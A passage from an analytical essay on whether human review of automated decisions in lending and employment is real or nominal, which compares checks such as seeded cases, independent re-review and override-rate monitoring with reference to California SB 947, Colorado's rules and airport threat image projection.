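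SmarterArticles uses Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore to show why the reviewer's work matters. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Its lawyer had written that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The company denied dismissing people automatically and said supervisors could override the process.

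SB 947 carries penalties of up to $500 per violation. Suppose that for each of those 300 dismissals, a careful investigation takes two hours at $60 an hour, while finding one supporting document takes ten minutes. The investigation costs $120 and the document $10. An employer that risked one $500 penalty per dismissal would find the document if it saw at least a 2% chance of being penalised for doing nothing. The investigation costs $110 more, so the employer would pay for it only if it saw at least a 22% chance of being penalised for finding just the document. Penalties for all 300 dismissals would total at most $150,000.

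The employer may have its own reason to investigate carefully, since it has to replace anyone it dismisses. If replacing a packer costs $1,000, spending the extra $110 on careful investigation pays for itself if it prevents one mistaken dismissal in every nine cases. Where workers are easy to replace, more of the incentive to investigate has to come from the penalty.

The word "primarily" also lets an employer avoid both the corroboration and the notice. It can say that the supervisor made the decision and that the software's score was only one of the things he considered. The packer may never learn that there was a score, and she can't sue under the Act in any case. The easiest response may therefore be to have supervisors write their own sentence about each dismissal, whether or not they investigate it.

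### Employers' objections and the replies

Employers object most to the cost of proving compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written to Colorado's attorney general for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or a grace period or staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

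The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind anyone. The promise might also protect much nominal review, since a firm that sincerely believes a click satisfies the law isn't violating it intentionally.

In an earlier letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) pointed out that a person can independently reach the same result as the software. The adopted rule allows for this, because an employer can rebut the presumption without having disagreed with the software. The objection is stronger in easy cases. A competent clerk may need only 20 seconds to refuse an applicant with no income, and may have little "substantial information" to record.

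The technology industry would prefer a narrower law. CCIA (2026), a trade association, told Colorado that the state's threshold for coverage was significantly lower than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A higher threshold would spare firms from documenting harmless uses of software, but it would also give them more reason to use a nominal reviewer.

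In October, the consumer and privacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted comments urging Colorado to adopt stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

California's main union federation sponsored SB 947. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the point was "that bosses should have souls". Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center described workers' fear of losing their jobs and the dehumanising experience of being controlled by an algorithm. These arguments don't depend on the reviewer catching many errors. A worker may reasonably want a person to answer for her dismissal even if the software was right. But a supervisor who attaches an old evaluation to her file without speaking to her gives her very little of that accountability.

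Danielle Ochs of Ogletree Deakins told the *Guardian* that California's new workplace laws "have teeth" but require too many steps for each tool. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, pointed out that only the government can enforce them. Both could be right, because employers have to pay for the paperwork even if the government never checks it.

The unions had already given up advance notice, which would have made inspection easier by at least letting a dismissed packer know there was software to ask about. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which automated systems they used in decisions about them. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because of its notification requirements, and SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has used a system against someone.

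### When the predictions can be tested

None of these duties applies yet, so nobody knows whether firms will review more carefully, produce more paperwork, or drop their reviewers or tools. The first evidence could come from Colorado and from California's privacy regulations after 1 January 2027, although the lawsuit may delay it in Colorado. SB 947 follows in July and the AI Act's main high-risk duties in December.

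From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many firms it has given time to fix a violation. Low numbers could mean that firms comply or that nobody is looking for violations. Comparing one company's practices across states would be more informative. If a national retailer switches off its hiring scores in Colorado but keeps them in Utah, the Colorado rules are a likely reason. If it keeps them in both and its Colorado managers only write longer notes, researchers could compare how long managers in the two states spend on each application and how often they reject good candidates.

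SB 947 will be harder to study because an employer that claims not to rely primarily on software doesn't have to send the notices that researchers would want to count. Researchers would need internal records showing how often supervisors depart from the software's recommendations, and whether that changes after July 2027. Under the AI Act, a rise in the number of trained overseers would show only that firms had enabled oversight, which they can do without giving overseers more time to read each file.

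## Which checks make nominal review more costly than real review?

A check on reviewers is informative if clerks who click through files fail it much more often than clerks who read them. But it changes a firm's behaviour only if passing it without real review costs the firm about as much as reviewing properly. The table applies five possible checks to the invented lender, which would need about ten full-time clerks to spend ten minutes on each of its 100,000 decisions a year.

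| Check | What it observes | Yearly cost to the lender | How to satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum review time** | How long each file stays open | Little to log, but €1,000,000 if clerks really spend ten minutes per file | Open many files at once |
| **Override-rate monitoring** | How often clerks change the result | Almost nothing | Reverse a quota of decisions |
| **Written reasons** | What the clerk wrote down | €200,000 at two minutes per file | Paste or generate the text |
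| **Independent re-review of 1,000 random files** | Errors that got past the clerks | €10,000 | Show the second reviewer the first one's answer |
| **Seeded cases, 37 per clerk** | Whether clerks catch known errors | About €26,000 if each takes an hour to prepare | Plant obvious errors or warn the clerks |

### Time, override rates and written reasons

A clerk can get around a rule that every file must stay open for ten minutes. She can open 120 files at once and spend five seconds on each, which takes ten minutes in total and costs the lender no more than before.

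A limit on the number of files per clerk per day is harder to evade, because an inspector can check it against the payroll. If the lender had to employ ten clerks anyway, nominal review would save it nothing, and having them read the files would gain it about €354,000 a year because it would pay for fewer errors. But the limit would also make the lender spend €800,000 on the 80,000 easy files, where catching an error costs more than the error does.

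Extra time doesn't guarantee attention, either. People who search for something rare often miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection used bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. These experiments tested only visual search. Clerks do need more than five seconds to judge a bank statement, but they may not spend the extra time reviewing it.

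Override rates are easy to monitor, but they show little about the quality of review unless the regulator also knows the software's error rate. Suppose the lender improves its software until only 0.2% of decisions are wrong, or 200 a year. Careful clerks who catch 60% of the errors and never overturn a correct decision will overturn 120 decisions, an override rate of 0.12%. If a regulator insisted on a rate of at least 1%, the clerks would have to overturn another 880 decisions that were right. With the original software, which makes 2,000 errors a year, an override rate of 0.12% would mean that the clerks were missing at least 94% of the errors.

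A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If the rate halves after a manager raises the daily targets, and neither the software nor the applicants have changed, the clerks are probably reading less.

Written reasons are useful to an auditor when they contain something the software didn't supply, such as a note that the plumber earns little every January. But a language model can now write a plausible reason for every file at almost no cost and find details like that in the bank statements, so a specific note is no longer good evidence that the clerk read anything. Employers have a reason to produce such notes in Colorado, where they can rebut the state's presumption with evidence of human analysis.

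### Reviewing a sample again

In an independent re-review, a second person decides a random sample of cases from scratch, and an auditor compares her decisions with the originals. In 1,000 of the lender's files, a second reviewer who caught every remaining error would find about 8 if the clerks had read the files and 20 if they had clicked through them.

A second reviewer probably won't find every error a clerk missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. The errors that get past careful clerks are also likely to be harder to find, so a re-review may make those clerks look better than they are.

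The result also doesn't show whether the clerks read the files. Eight errors in 1,000 might mean that they did, or that nobody did and the software was wrong only 0.8% of the time. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to fine the lender for nominal review, but hardly at all to applicants, because the same number of them suffer either way.

To keep the re-review independent, someone outside the lender should draw the sample, and the second reviewer shouldn't see what the software or the clerk decided. If her manager also runs the lending team, she may still learn which answer the manager wants. Bank supervisors had the same concern when they asked for "effective challenge".

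### Seeded cases

Seeding cases with known errors lets an auditor measure the clerk's performance separately from the software's. Even a few seeded cases can identify the worst reviewers. A clerk who catches 60% of errors has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing five seeded errors in a row, while a clerk who catches only 1% has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵).

An auditor needs more cases to detect smaller differences between clerks. Telling a clerk who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 40% takes about 37 seeded errors, if the auditor accepts about a 5% chance of wrongly failing the better clerk and wants about an 80% chance of correctly failing the worse one (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). Five cases are enough to justify investigating a clerk who may be reading nothing, but too few to use for setting bonuses.

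This arithmetic assumes that the cases are equally hard and that missing one doesn't make missing the next more likely. A clerk who averaged 60% by catching every obvious error and no subtle ones would fail a test of five subtle errors.

The auditor also has to plant files that the software got right, because a clerk who rejects nine outputs in ten without reading them would catch all five planted errors 59% of the time. Adding five correct files would expose her, since she would approve all five only once in 100,000 attempts.

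Seeded cases, which contain planted errors, could make substantive review cheaper for the lender than nominal review. On the earlier figures, this would happen if nominal review raised the lender's yearly chance of a €10 million fine by at least 6.4 percentage points. Suppose a regulator plants five errors at each of a random sample of lenders and fines any lender whose clerks miss all five. A lender that clicks through its files would fail 95% of these tests and a careful one would fail 1%, so the regulator would need to test only about 7% of lenders a year.

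A 1% chance of wrongly fining a careful lender €10 million is still too high. With ten seeded errors, that chance falls to about one in 9,500, while the lender whose reviewers just click through still fails 90% of the time.

The regulator needs access to the clerks' queue to run this test, because if it only sent in fake applications, the software might get them right. Somebody at the lender will therefore probably know about the test and could warn the clerks.

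### Fake weapons at airports

Airports have long experience with these problems. In a method called threat image projection, their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then show the security officer whether she caught it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as Britain retained it in 2023, requires airports that use threat image projection for on-the-job training to have at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. The machine must not reveal that a fake is coming, and it must be able to store each officer's results for at least 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and relevant. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging anyone, just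 as five seeded loan files are too few to rank two clerks.

At one large European airport, officers caught 88% of the fake threat images, but that figure probably overstates how well they would detect real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport's images. About a third looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

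In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same researchers (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much this mattered by having 83 officers search images with and without fakes. Fakes at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but removing that clue would have lowered the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out images of simple, uncluttered baggage lowered the rate more, by about 10 points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

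A lender that writes its own seeded cases has a similar problem and a motive not to fix it. Its staff could plant errors that almost anyone would notice, such as a refusal issued to the wrong person, and then report an excellent score.

Some American airports had trouble running their tests. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14% of airports had sent in no results from threat images in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, had switched off the threat images on some new machines for long periods because of software problems. The TSA has since carried out GAO's (2016) recommendation on the missing data.

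The TSA also tested checkpoints by having people carry prohibited items through them. Local staff usually organised these tests and struggled to find testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, officers did worse than in the local tests. The gap later narrowed, which TSA officials attributed to better communication with the local managers. A lender's own tests could well be less reliable than the airports' tests, because a lender can profit from unread files, while airports don't profit from missed bombs.

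### Do seeded cases improve detection?

Seeded cases might also help people find real errors, because they make targets seem less rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched a screen for a T or an O among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the real targets without seeded trials and 75.6% with them.

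In another experiment, with 160 students, seeding one letter improved detection of that letter but not of a letter that was never seeded. Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often and didn't search more of the screen. If the lender seeds only misread winter incomes, its clerks may get better at spotting those but not at noticing a debt that belongs to someone else.

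Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared seeded cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram, keeping the first readers' workload the same. Volunteers searched for letters in one experiment and for simulated tumours in the other. With seeded cases, the volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that volunteers had become better at telling targets from non-targets, and advised against a clinical trial. But they also cite two studies, on cervical cancer screening and baggage screening, in which bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability.

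Using seeded cases to improve detection would cost far more than using them to test clerks. Becker and colleagues' first experiment had one seeded trial for every five real ones. At that ratio, the lender would add 20,000 files a year, which would cost €200,000 in review time alone. If its clerks improved as much as the students in the eye-tracking experiment did, they would catch about 152 more errors, at roughly €1,300 each. That would be worth it for society, because each error does €3,000 of harm, but not for the lender, which pays only €300 per error. The clerks may also improve less than the students did, because reading loan files is very different from looking for a letter T.

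### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to test whether a firm meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist based on Article 14, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In the second, an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. Researchers can also compare different screens or working conditions to see which help overseers most.

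A checklist is cheaper than an experiment, but it can grow without limit as auditors add items on skills or shift lengths. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but its results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear whether a firm would have to repeat it after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. This approach would miss much nominal review, because a firm whose clerks click through files can still get a clear result on the checklist. It would be better to test firms at random, or whenever their caseload leaves clerks too little time to read the files.

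They also warn that, without concrete standards, a firm could claim afterwards that almost any form of oversight was the best possible. A regulator could prevent this by setting a pass mark before the test. Seeded cases suit this approach when experts agree on the right answer, as they would about a misread bank statement. They work less well for fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

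Even a simple test would be expensive for small firms. A firm with 500 decisions a year spends €5,000 on ten-minute reviews. Preparing and reviewing 37 seeded cases would cost it about €2,600 more, unless a regulator or trade body supplied the cases.

### Replacing review of every case

Lawmakers could instead require human review only when someone appeals, and make firms test their systems before using them and pay for the harm the decisions cause. Britain already requires human intervention on request for most solely automated decisions, but it doesn't make deployers strictly liable for the results.

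This approach is easiest to justify if oversight is meant to reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Reviewing every case is one way to reduce harm, but it is often expensive.

Reviewing AI output can also be dispiriting. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI tended to misgrade. Their complaints might have been different with more time.

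Suppose the lender replaces universal review with its two validators, who cost €204,000 a year and cut its errors from 2,000 to 1,500. Suppose also that the remaining 1,500 errors are all wrong refusals, that a fifth of the people affected appeal, and that reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. With 1,000 appeals in all, the reviews cost €10,000 and correct 180 errors. The validators, the appeal reviews and the harm from the 1,320 uncorrected errors together cost society about €4.2 million. That is less than nominal review of every file (€5.9 million) but more than substantive review of every file (€3.4 million).

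Liability could improve the result, because a lender that had to pay the full €3,000 for each error would have good reason to review the hard files too. But this works only if the lender can afford to pay and the victims, or someone acting for them, make it pay.

One objection is that people deserve to have a person consider their case, however accurate the software is. Faas and colleagues note that oversight also has an ethical purpose, because it preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. A right of appeal only partly meets this objection, since the plumber can ask for a person's attention only after a machine has refused him. A five-second click by a reviewer doesn't meet it at all, and may mislead him about who decided. Lawmakers could keep mandatory review for decisions where dignity matters most, such as dismissing a worker or taking a child into care, and enforce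 it with caseload limits and seeded cases.

Errors in unusual cases are harder to catch. Suppose 500 of the lender's 100,000 applicants have seasonal income, and the software gets 40% of their applications wrong because it misinterprets that income. A test on 1,000 random applications would include about five of these applicants and two of the errors, which a tester could easily overlook. Testers can include more seasonal workers, but only if they suspect a problem with seasonal income. A clerk who reads every file might notice a problem that nobody had predicted.

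That is a good reason to keep some human review of cases that nobody has appealed, though not necessarily all of them. The clerk has to recognise the rare problem, and the low-prevalence effect suggests she often won't. The lender could send her the applications least like those in its test data, along with a random selection of the rest.

The third objection is that many people never appeal. Some may not know that software made the decision, or that it was wrong. Others may be too ill or busy to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its batch denials. If a firm pays only when someone appeals, it has little reason to prevent errors that affect people who don't, and some reason to make appealing difficult.

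Random re-review could help with this too. If an outside reviewer found 15 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, a regulator could charge the lender for an estimated 1,500 errors a year, whether or not anyone had complained. But 15 errors in the sample are consistent with about 800 to 2,500 in the whole year. A larger sample would narrow that range but cost more. The lender would also owe money to people whom nobody had identified, so lawmakers would have to decide who received it.
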